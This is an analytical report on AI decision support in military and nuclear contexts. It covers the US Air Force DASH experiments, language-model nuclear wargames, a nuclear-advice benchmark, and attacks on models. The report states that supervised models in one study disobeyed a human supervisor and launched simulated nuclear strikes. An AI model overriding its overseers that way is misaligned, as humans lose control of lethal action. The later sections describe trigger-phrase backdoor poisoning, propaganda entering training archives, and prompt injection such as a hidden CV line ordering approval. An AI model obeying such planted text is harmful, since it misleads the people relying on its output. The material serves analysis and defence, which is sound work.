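Since 2025, the US Air Force has run experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) with serving personnel. Software teams, mostly from companies, get about two weeks to build a tool for one step of battle management, the work of directing aircraft, sensors and weapons during a fight. Battle managers then work through simulated missions with and without the tool, while the organisers deliberately keep them busy.

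*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an official news release issued after the first sprint, quoted the colonel in charge as saying that machine support could dramatically speed up decisions and improve them. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported the Air Force's claim of a sevenfold gain in speed with no more mistakes than people made.

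The second sprint, in July 2025, was about choosing the best weapon for a target. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the AI made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced thirty times as many options as people did, and was "on par" with them in accuracy. In the third sprint, in September, the task was to produce whole courses of action, such as how to attack a distant target or move aircraft from a damaged base. The May 2026 experiment, MASH, chained three tools together.

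| Experiment | People without AI | AI tools | Quality reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, 2025 | not given | about 7 times faster | no more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | error rates like people's; about 70% valid for one tool |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | about 19 minutes, 48% of options usable | under a minute | 97% usable for the best tool |
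| MASH, May 2026 | one task in 50 to 60 minutes | five or six tasks in that time | analysis unfinished |

The speed figures depend on what the Air Force counts. In the second sprint, the tools delivered a batch of options 120 times faster than people, or 400 times faster per option. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* instead reports a sixteenfold gain, a figure from Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the experiments. One participating airman said the process took about ten minutes by hand, not sixteen.

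Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the experiments, told Breaking Defense that not all the machine-made plans in the second sprint were viable. The mistakes were subtle, such as leaving out the right kind of sensor for the weather. People also make mistakes, so this is consistent with the claim that the tools matched them, but a reviewer has to know a lot about sensors to notice such an omission. Ohlund said that a single correction would have raised the share of one tool's recommendations that were valid from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent. That is encouraging for the developers, but a crew using the tool that day would have received valid recommendations only about 70 percent of the time.

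The third sprint produced the most impressive comparison. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, 97 percent of the best tool's options were "viable and tactically valid", about twice the rate for people. Ohlund himself listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026):

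- The problems deliberately took the crews outside their normal training, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
- Everyone worked from unclassified approximations of the real data, which the crews did not know.
- People had about 20 pages of briefing documents to absorb and then an hour under pressure, and they forgot or misremembered details. The software did not.
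- The company behind the 97 percent tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance beforehand.
- None of the tools was ready for operational use.

The 97 percent is therefore partly due to the people who prepared the data, and an enemy would not give them time to do that. The figure also compares the best of several tools with the typical human result. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports the other tools' scores, the number of operators or how the judges decided that an option was viable. The simulation did not fully include weather, the source of subtle mistakes in the second sprint, so staff added its effects by hand.

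The result still has some value despite these caveats, because commanders do face unfamiliar problems under pressure. Software that stores every missile's range could help most when the crew lacks the relevant expertise. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the output "80% solutions" and a good starting point.

The experiments have continued in 2026. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the early MASH results showed the same acceleration, though data analysis was still under way. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reported in September that a later sprint put a Space Force officer in charge of the crew and measured workload, and that the organisers wanted successful tools to move to classified networks.

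### Why a stopwatch is not enough

A staff that receives ten options in eight seconds still has to make a decision. Suppose 70 percent of the options are usable, good and bad ones are mixed at random, and checking one takes four minutes. The staff check the options in order until one passes.

| What the staff do | Average time | Chance the chosen plan is unusable |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first option unchecked | 8 seconds | 30% |
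| Check, but overlook half of the bad options | about 5 minutes | 18% |
| Check and catch every bad option | about 6 minutes | 0% |

Staff who check nothing finish fastest, and those who check but overlook faults finish sooner than those who find them, because they reject fewer options. Ranking the three groups by speed alone would therefore reverse their order by how well they catch faults. Claude's subtle errors would put a real staff somewhere near the middle group, who check but overlook faults.

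Staff who check carefully still take less than the sixteen minutes that people needed without AI, so the tool is worth having. But checking takes up nearly all of their time and cuts the tool's speed advantage from 120-fold to less than threefold. A more reliable tool or a quicker way to check options could reduce the time further, but faster software would make little difference.

Quality alone would also be a poor measure, because a perfect plan for striking a launcher is useless if the launcher has driven away. Producing more options, a number the Air Force also reports, can reduce both speed and quality. Two companies in the second sprint each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or some 300 per problem. Checking 300 options at four minutes each would take 20 hours, so in practice what the crew sees depends on the ranking. An experiment would have to test the ranking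 separately, because a tool with 97 percent usable options could still rank the worst ones first.

"Usable" also has a narrow meaning here, since a tactically valid strike that destroys its target can still start a war nobody wanted. According to Breaking Defense, producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing a plan.

### Language models, explanations and confidence scores

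Much of the recent experimental work on analysts and language models comes from cyber security. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of an AI assistant in a team that monitors computer networks for intrusions, describes research by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries that a language model wrote alone often left out critical details or added errors. Working with the model could reduce analysts' effort, and it made the summaries more readable and consistent. However, a well-written summary with a missing fact is harder to doubt than a clumsy one.

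The same study describes work by Singh and colleagues, who analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts put to language models over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help interpreting raw data and polishing their writing, and made the decisions themselves. They were dealing with real intrusions, but without a comparison group the research cannot show whether their decisions improved.

Research on intelligence from public sources has the same gap. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of this research, notes that none of the papers it covers tests whether AI support makes decisions faster, more accurate or better calibrated. Analysts are well calibrated if, for example, events they call 80 percent likely happen about 80 percent of the time. In one evaluation the review describes, models could draft structured reports for the early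 stages of an investigation, but none wrote a report that analysts would accept on complex questions, such as who was behind an attack.

The evidence on explanations is also indirect. According to DefenseScoop, the software in the second DASH sprint often gave reasons for its ranking, and this made battle managers more confident in their choices, which is an improvement only if the choices are right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs for reducing automation bias make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

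An experiment could test whether explanations or confidence scores improve judgement by showing them to half of a group of officers and comparing how often each half rejects bad advice and accepts good advice. Measuring trust alone would not be enough, because a persuasive explanation could make officers accept more bad advice as well as more good advice. The West Point experiment came close to this test by describing how well tested the adviser was, but that description applied to the whole system, while a confidence score varies from one answer to the next.

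### From volunteers to commanders

Horowitz and Kahn defend using members of the public as participants partly by arguing that fairly junior personnel, not White House officials, identify aircraft. The defence is fair, but it also limits what the results can show about ministers and generals. A seven-second choice between friend and enemy resembles the work of an air-defence crew, but has little in common with a minister's decision to move missile batteries, which may take a day and depend on several reports.

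Real stakes could make people rely on AI advice more or less. Earlier research suggests that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise, but also that they rely more on automation when time is short. A commander in a crisis faces both conditions, and studies of volunteers in calm settings cannot show which effect would be stronger.

The adviser's reliability matters more. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. People have no reason to relax with an adviser that is wrong half the time for ten rounds, but an officer whose system has been right every day for six months has good reason to, and may stop checking before it fails. The 8 percent rate among cadets therefore probably understates the rate for a reliable system in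 long use. Horowitz and Kahn mention the fatal Patriot missile errors of 2003, in which established practice favoured the automated settings.

The aircraft experiments also measured only mistakes caused by wrong advice. They gave participants no chance to make the mistakes that happen when software fails to flag something, such as when an analyst never looks at a picture of a launcher because the detector did not mark it.

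A headquarters may tell its staff to act on an AI system's output, whereas the cadets in the experiment had no standing orders. An officer who follows bad advice under such a procedure is doing her job, and Kahn and colleagues point out that the blame then lies with the senior officers who wrote it. They suggest laboratory experiments with whole teams to study this problem. They also want the test repeated with sergeants and mid-career officers, who have more experience than cadets and less recent schooling.

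The DASH crews are the closest match to real users, because they do this work for a living and the organisers put them under stress. The published results don't include a count of bad options that crews approved. The Air Force could easily get one at its next exercise by adding a few faulty options to the list, each with a mistake as subtle as Claude's missing sensor, and recording how many the crew would have sent to the commander.

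## Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can put a language model through the same simulated nuclear crisis twenty times, casting it as either the leader or the leader's adviser. They could not repeat a crisis this way with a real president.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of language models in simulated crises. In each game, one model played every country and could send messages, build trade links, mount cyberattacks, invade or launch nuclear weapons, according to Discover Magazine's *AI wargames more likely to end in nuclear attack*. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models escalated early on. Peaceful actions remained more common, but most of the models occasionally jumped to violence or nuclear strikes.

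In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) quotes the milder finding that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and depend heavily on the scenario. Companies have since replaced the models of 2024, but comparisons with human experts are still rare in this field.

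### One simulated crisis from briefing to final score

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested three more recent models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models lead rival states, Alpha and Beta, which resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads but only 16 army divisions, and Beta has 347 warheads and 140 divisions. Each model receives a biography of the leader it plays, an intelligence assessment of the other side and one of seven scenarios. In one scenario, the states compete for deposits of rare minerals, and whoever controls more territory after 15 turns gets everything.

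The models choose from 30 actions. They see only descriptions, while the program attaches a hidden number to each.

| Hidden number | Actions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | 8 | surrender, withdrawal, small concessions |
| 0 | 1 | all forces return to their starting positions |
| 3 to 100 | 11 | protests, sanctions, air strikes, all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | 4 | nuclear alerts, a test explosion, a threat against enemy forces |
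| 450 to 725 | 3 | nuclear strikes on military targets |
| 850 and 950 | 2 | threats to destroy cities, a final warning |
| 1,000 | 1 | nuclear attack on the capital and other cities |

A turn goes as follows:

1. Each model assesses the situation, the other side's credibility and its own ability to forecast.
2. It predicts the other side's next action.
3. It announces an intention publicly and chooses an action privately. The two need not match.
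4. The program reveals both actions at once and shifts territory towards the side that escalated further, in proportion to the gap between the two numbers.
5. It deducts losses from both armies.
6. If an action scores 125 or more, the program may raise it by one to three steps to imitate an accident. The chance is 5, 10 or 15 percent, depending on how likely the model thought a miscalculation was. The other side sees only the raised action.

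A game ends when one side leads by five points of territory, surrenders or runs out of time, or when both choose all-out nuclear war.

Suppose Alpha sends ground troops forward (70) while Beta imposes limited sanctions (20). The gap of 50 wins Alpha territory. If Beta then threatens Alpha's forces with nuclear weapons (350) while Alpha keeps advancing, the gap is 280 in Beta's favour, and Beta more than recovers its loss. Under another rule, threats against cities count as only 350 until one side has used a nuclear weapon. Payne included this rule to separate threats from use, but it means the first battlefield nuclear strike, at 450, wins more territory than a threat to destroy the enemy's cities. The models could not see the numbers, but they saw the results of every earlier turn.

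### What happened in 21 games

Payne ran 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Nine had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Each model played 14 times, if both sides count when it faced a copy of itself. His percentages correspond to these numbers of appearances:

| Highest action reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
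| 125 or more | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| 450 or more | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| 850 or more | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 2, both by accident |

No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was returning all forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7 percent of choices. Threats rarely worked. After one side took an action at the nuclear level, the other reduced its own escalation only a quarter of the time.

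GPT-5.2's behaviour varied most between games. Its median highest action was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline, and won six of eight with one. In a scenario about the survival of the government, it acted with restraint for 18 turns, then chose several battlefield nuclear strikes on turn 19, just before the deadline. The accident rule raised these strikes to all-out nuclear war.

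Payne concludes that a model that looks safe in one test may be dangerous in another, so testers should vary the time pressure. He suspects that GPT-5.2 was restrained because of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer. He also suspects that deadlines can overcome this training. He says that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this explanation.

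The deadline games also had more alarming briefings. In one, the models read that success required "decisive nuclear action", and Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from the rest of a scenario. The best evidence for his view is the contest over minerals, where GPT-5.2 reached at least 450 in both of its deadline games even though the briefing did not mention nuclear weapons. But the briefing made that contest winner-takes-all, so a losing player had nothing to gain by holding back.

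### How much of the escalation came from the rules

Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets short of all-out war, in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives the same percentage for nuclear threats, which is a separate finding. The figure for use is probably somewhat too high because it seems to count every action that scored 450 or more. That includes threats at 850 and 950, which Payne says players made three times without an earlier nuclear strike. An accident could also turn a threat at 350 into a strike at 450, and accidents happened in 86 percent of games.

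*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Payne's totals mix accidents with choices. The objection to the totals is fair, because his table includes both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars in its total even though the accident rule caused them. Payne explains this in the text and says that only Gemini chose an all-out war, but several of his footnotes state that GPT-5.2 "chose" it.

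A bigger problem is that the game rewards escalation. On turn 11 of a 12-turn standoff, Claude led by 3.98 points and needed five to win. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won outright, a swing of about nine points. Concessions have the lowest numbers on the scale and so tend to lose territory. A person told to win this game might also refuse to concede, and no people played it, so the refusals cannot show that models are more stubborn than human leaders.

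Payne answers a related objection, that the Cold War setting taught the models to behave like Cold War leaders. He says that a familiar setting lets them use what they have learned about strategy, that each model kept its style whether it played Alpha or Beta, and that the three behaved very differently under identical briefings. This shows that the briefing did not dictate every choice, but comparing the models would not reveal a pressure that pushed all three to escalate. Some of the reasoning that Payne treats as characteristic of a model also repeats the prompt. For example, Gemini described its style as "intuitive with bravado", the exact phrase in the biography of Beta's leader.

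League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, got a very different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states in which models wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. With no set goals, the two sides avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. They also avoided war when the analysts gave one side extra battlefield nuclear weapons. The two sides used nuclear weapons only after the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

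League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and admit that they cannot tell whether the missing goals or the free choice of moves caused the difference from Payne's results. They propose testing one fixed model in one scenario with and without a goal, and with and without a list of moves, which would take a few hundred runs. If goals matter most, militaries would need to worry about how an officer words a request as well as which model they buy.

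Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute models' escalation to the texts they learn from. Books on nuclear strategy discuss threats and resolve at length but say little about ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, to convince enemies, while officials express their doubts in private. Panda and Reddie therefore find the escalation unsurprising, and argue that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how people would fight a nuclear war. Payne partly agrees. He explains in *Shall we play a game?* (2026) that he wanted to know why models act as they do. He also hopes to use them to study human crises, but only after researchers have established where their reasoning matches people's.

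The third version of League and Dawson's game is evidence against training texts as a complete explanation, because the models had been trained on the same texts in all three versions. The texts could still explain why models turn to nuclear threats once they have something to win.

### A benchmark of nuclear advice

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models for recommendations without simulating the consequences. It is a joint project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, which sells data and testing services for AI. It follows *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), which measured models' diplomatic preferences more broadly. Jensen and colleagues say earlier research on foreign policy advice found that models differ widely and that their answers depend on which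 country they advise.

The new benchmark has 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and 25 each about arms control, stopping another country's nuclear programme, and deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. In the escalation scenarios, a model can recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by inserting different real countries and extra sentences. They put each prompt to eight models five times, shuffling the options each time, and collected 380,560 responses.

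The models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. They recommended nuclear threats much more often. The share of answers recommending either nuclear threats or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 percent for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models.

Many models also changed their advice when asked again:

| Model | Same escalation answer all five times | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers to one prompt |
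|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All eight | 43% | 24% |

Part of this variation comes from the test itself, because the researchers used a setting that leaves some randomness in each answer and changed the order of the options every time. A ministry could get steadier advice by choosing a setting with less randomness, but the advice would be no better founded. Gemini's answers varied least in these scenarios, and it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, at 1.9 percent.

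Averaged over the eight models, nuclear options made up 31 percent of the advice to North Korea, 20 percent to Pakistan and 10 percent to the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because countries have different strategies and Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use. The models may also be repeating official positions. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. If Panda and Reddie are right that governments overstate their resolve in public, an analyst who asks a model what North Korea would do may get an answer that reflects the country's public statements more than its plans.

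Wording mattered less than the country. Sentences saying that the nation's survival was at stake and that a large nuclear strike was possible raised the nuclear share by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but made no significant difference to the other five models. Language may matter more. Jensen and colleagues, whose own prompts were all in English, report Touchent's finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

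The fixed answer options also limit the results. The researchers repeated a sample of the prompts with "None of the above" as an extra choice. In arms control, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The main test had offered only cooperation or refusal, so the finding that GLM and Gemini refused about 70 percent of the time may largely reflect the lack of a conditional option. The problem affects the escalation results less, because models chose "None of the above" in only 12 of 64 answers.

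No human experts answered the same questions. Jensen and colleagues explain that experts disagree sharply, so they would have needed a wide range of people, which they recommend for future work. This is a good argument for a large panel, but without human answers the percentages are hard to judge. If experienced officials recommended nuclear threats in 30 percent of these scenarios, even GLM's rate would be low by comparison.

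### Why the results look so far apart

Nuclear use appeared in under 2 percent of answers in one study and in 95 percent of games in the other, but a game contains many decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two players choosing on each turn. If each choice independently had a 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half of the games would include at least one. The remaining gap could come from the scoring, the briefings, the pressure of a continuing conflict or the different models. GPT-5.2 was the only model in both studies, and it reached 450 or more in 9 of its 14 appearances in Payne's games, so differences between models cannot explain the whole gap.

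Newer versions have replaced the models Payne tested, as he expected they soon would, so his exact percentages are mainly of historical interest. A weakness that depends on the situation could still persist in newer models, and a tester would not find it by asking each question once without a deadline.

### Models as advisers and models in command

The models Payne tested gave orders that took effect at once, while Xu and colleagues tested models with a human supervisor. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* reports that some of the supervised models disobeyed the supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes, and that better reasoning did not prevent this. Removing a model's ability to launch weapons would prevent such strikes. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea,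 have said that people will keep control of nuclear use.

Such promises do not cover bad advice. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools that readily suggest nuclear threats could make such threats seem normal to the people who use them. They did not test this, since nobody received the advice. A model that suggests a nuclear threat in a fifth of its answers may do little harm if a staff of ten rejects the suggestion every time, but a lot of harm if a tired official passes it on.

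The forecasts in Payne's games may matter more than the actions for judging a model as an adviser, because a minister is more likely to ask a model what the enemy will do than to let it decide. Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the truth 66 percent of the time, GPT-5.2's 59 percent and Gemini's 51 percent. A 50-point margin is lenient at the lower end of the scale, where a forecast of limited sanctions (20) counts as correct if the enemy launches a ground attack (70). Between 6 and 11 percent of forecasts underestimated the enemy by 200 points or more. One of these errors came in the 12-turn standoff, when Claude took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness and expected a demonstration explosion, not the threat that lost Claude the game. The models were predicting other models, so their scores may not apply to human enemies.

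Tests against real history have a different weakness, because a model may reproduce events from its training data. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of the state of the game. Testers could instead use unpublished records of wargames between human players, hiding the last moves and asking models to predict them.

League and Dawson, writing in their own names and not for their laboratory or the government, call for a research programme with access to classified information and senior leaders. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) repeats the company's view that AI should support human judgment and not make nuclear decisions. Jensen and colleagues' advice on testing would also suit officials who buy such systems. They recommend asking each question several times, shuffling the options, changing the country, and testing the complete product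 with its own instructions and documents, since it may behave differently from the bare model. An officer can do part of this herself by asking the same question five times. If two answers recommend a nuclear threat and three do not, she knows not to present any one of them to a minister as the computer's assessment.

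## Tests of deliberate manipulation

The models in the simulated crises gave dangerous or inconsistent advice even though nobody was trying to sabotage them. A real opponent might interfere with the data a model learns from, the pictures and signals it receives, the documents it looks up, or the model file itself. The result may look the same to a minister in each case, a fluent summary or plausible count that is wrong, but her technicians need to know where the opponent interfered because each point of attack needs a different defence.

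### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning can make a model worse in general or bias it on one subject. It can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. An assistant with a backdoor might summarise reports correctly for a year, then mislead the analyst about the first report that contains the phrase. Testers would not have found the backdoor before approving the assistant if they had never entered the phrase.

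Earlier research on poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. If attackers needed a fixed share, larger models would be harder to poison because they learn from more text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 0.1 percent is about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a small, fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough to manipulate a language model. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text,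 meant to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the attack still worked on them even though poisoned documents made up only 0.00016 percent of their training tokens.

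Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, the researchers continued training a model of 6.9 billion parameters so that it switched from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned a small Meta Llama model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests only when a trigger appeared. Fine-tuning is the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. For Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

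The 250-document result comes from a laboratory and has several limits. A model of 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish, which is harmless, and teaching a model to understate one country's missile numbers might take many more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic safety training, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. They also put the documents into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters.

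The US National Security Agency (NSA) and five other agencies, including the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), issued guidance on securing AI data (NSA, 2025). The guidance regards the poisoning of huge collections of web data as a viable threat even from attackers with few resources, and estimates that gaining enough control of one image collection could cost as little as $60. These collections are often only lists of links, and the content behind a link can change after someone has checked it. The guidance recommends storing a digital fingerprint of each item and discarding anything that no longer matches. It also recommends that developers record where their data came from and screen out anomalies before training.

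NSA suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples if there are few of them. This advice looks weaker since the 250-document study, in which Souly and colleagues found that clean data mixed in with the poison made almost no difference. Clean training after the poisoning did weaken the language-switching backdoor, but slowly and at uneven speeds.

NSA's warning sign for an attack is also imperfect. According to its guidance, gradual changes in a model's performance suggest that real-world conditions have drifted from its training data, while abrupt and dramatic changes suggest an attacker. But the launcher detector's performance changed abruptly when snow fell, with no attacker involved, and a backdoor causes no change until someone uses it.

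### Propaganda in a public web archive

For text gathered from the open web, NSA recommends that developers check for consensus, for example by trusting a picture's caption only if the same pairing appears on many different websites. But an opponent can also run many websites. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reports that the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin sites, has published more than 3.7 million articles that recycle content from Russian news outlets and questionable Telegram channels.

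*Pravda in the pipeline* (DFRLab, 2026) reports how much of this material has reached Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training data. The archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

Common Crawl's monthly releases contain roughly 2 billion items each, so even if all 40,000 pages were in a single release, they would make up only one item in 50,000. They are 160 times as many as the 250 documents in the poisoning study, which DFRLab cites, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable. The 250 documents all trained the model to give one response to a phrase that appeared nowhere else in the training text, whereas a propaganda article about Ukraine competes with everything else about Ukraine in the training text.

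A page in the archive does not necessarily reach a model. Meta, for example, filters its data before training. DFRLab could not test the Pravda pages properly because the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, had training data that ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab instead tested older material by giving the model the opening of an article and checking whether the model produced the rest.

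| Material | Copies in the archive | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An article by the Russian state outlet RT about "biolabs" in Ukraine | at least 17 in 2023 | reproduced almost word for word |
| A site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation | nearly 10,000 pages | not reproduced |
| News pages of Glassbridge, a pro-China network | pages without readable text | not reproduced |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release | not given | reproduced almost word for word |

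The Glassbridge pages failed because they load their text in a way that the archive's software cannot read, so the software stored empty pages. DFRLab concludes that the success of such efforts varies greatly, often by chance.

None of this shows what a chatbot would tell an official. A model that can recite an RT article may still describe its claims as false when someone asks about them. The test also used a raw model, without the further training that turns it into an assistant. The test therefore does not establish DFRLab's prediction that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew" future models' answers. DFRLab also states that only complete retraining removes poison from a model. That is a stronger claim than the experiments of Souly and colleagues support, since training on clean data sometimes weakened the poison.

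Direct tests of chatbots have produced mixed results. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) notes that some studies found leading models repeating the network's narratives up to 33 percent of the time, while its own study found that popular models rarely cite the network's links. Both findings can be true because a model can repeat a claim without citing the site that spread it. An official reading such an answer would see a plausible sentence with no sign of its origin.

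DFRLab recommends that developers audit archives such as Common Crawl and remove this material before training models on them. Smaller companies and the makers of open models need this advice most, because they rely more on public data and tend to check it less.

### Misleading a sensor

An opponent can change a system's inputs without touching its training data. Suppose the army in the border example paints a pattern on the roofs of 80 of its 100 launchers, and the detector misses all 80. It still finds 18 of the other 20 and raises the same 495 false alerts, so the total number of alerts falls from 585 to 513. To the minister, this 12 percent drop looks like an ordinary week or a slight easing of tension.

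Such patterns can work on real objects. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues reported that a few black and white stickers on a stop sign made image software read it as a speed limit sign in about 85 percent of the video frames they filmed from a moving car. A driver would still have seen a stop sign. However, the researchers knew exactly how the software worked. An enemy would need a stolen copy or a similar model to practise on.

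Cruder methods work without such knowledge. In his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a test for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which eight US Marines tried to approach a sensor trained to detect people. All eight reached it undetected. Two somersaulted across the ground, two hid under a cardboard box and one walked along disguised as a fir tree. This is an anecdote from a one-day trial of an early system, and better training data might have fixed that weakness. Even so, the Marines took only hours to find several ways round software that engineers had spent days training.

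The best defence is again a second detector that uses radar, because paint that confuses a camera does not affect a radar image. This time, the radar detector should search the whole area, not just the places where the photographic detector raised an alert. The NSA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommend the related method of training several models on different data and investigating when they disagree. As with the two detectors, this works best if the models make their mistakes independently. It also costs more, and the Australian agency concedes that it may be impractical where the risk is low.

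The spot check of 200 random pictures that would have exposed the winter failure also helps against deliberate manipulation. If 80 launchers are hidden among nearly 10,000 unmarked pictures, the sample has about an 80% chance of including at least one.

### Hidden instructions in documents

Language models used in offices often look up documents and base their answers on them. An opponent can exploit this by publishing false reports where the models will find them. DFRLab considers this easier to fix than poisoned training data, because an agency can block the website as soon as it notices the false reports.

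An attacker can also hide an instruction in the document, a method called prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the NCSC, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. A hidden line in one applicant's CV instructs the model to approve him, and the model does so. In an intelligence agency, a line hidden in a captured manual might instruct the software to describe a brigade as being on exercise. The analyst would see a summary with the wrong conclusion, and might not find the line even if she opened the manual.

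Prompt injection works because a language model receives the developer's instructions and the stranger's document as one stretch of text and predicts what should come next. Databases had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could act as a command. Engineers solved it by making the database treat commands and data separately, but a language model has no such separation. David C therefore thinks that nobody may ever be able to stop prompt injection completely, and he advises buyers to beware of products that claim to do so.

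Filters help less than their success rates suggest. If a filter catches 99 of every 100 hidden instructions and an attacker sends 100 differently worded ones, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63 percent. David C is particularly wary of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

He recommends limiting the damage instead. When a model reads text from a stranger, it should have no more power than the stranger would. A model that reads emails from the public, for example, should not be able to open personnel files. Ordinary software should enforce these limits, so that they do not depend on the model's judgment. Agencies should also log what the model tries to do, because attackers usually fail several times before they succeed. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it should not use a language model for that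 task.

These limits suit a program that acts, such as one that sends payments. They protect a decision-maker less, because a decision support system does harm through the summaries it must be free to write. An agency could apply the same principle to reading by having one copy of the model summarise web pages and another summarise reports from agents. A hidden line on a web page could then not change the minister's summary of the agents' reports, but neither copy could find connections between the two sets of sources.

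### Tampering with the model itself

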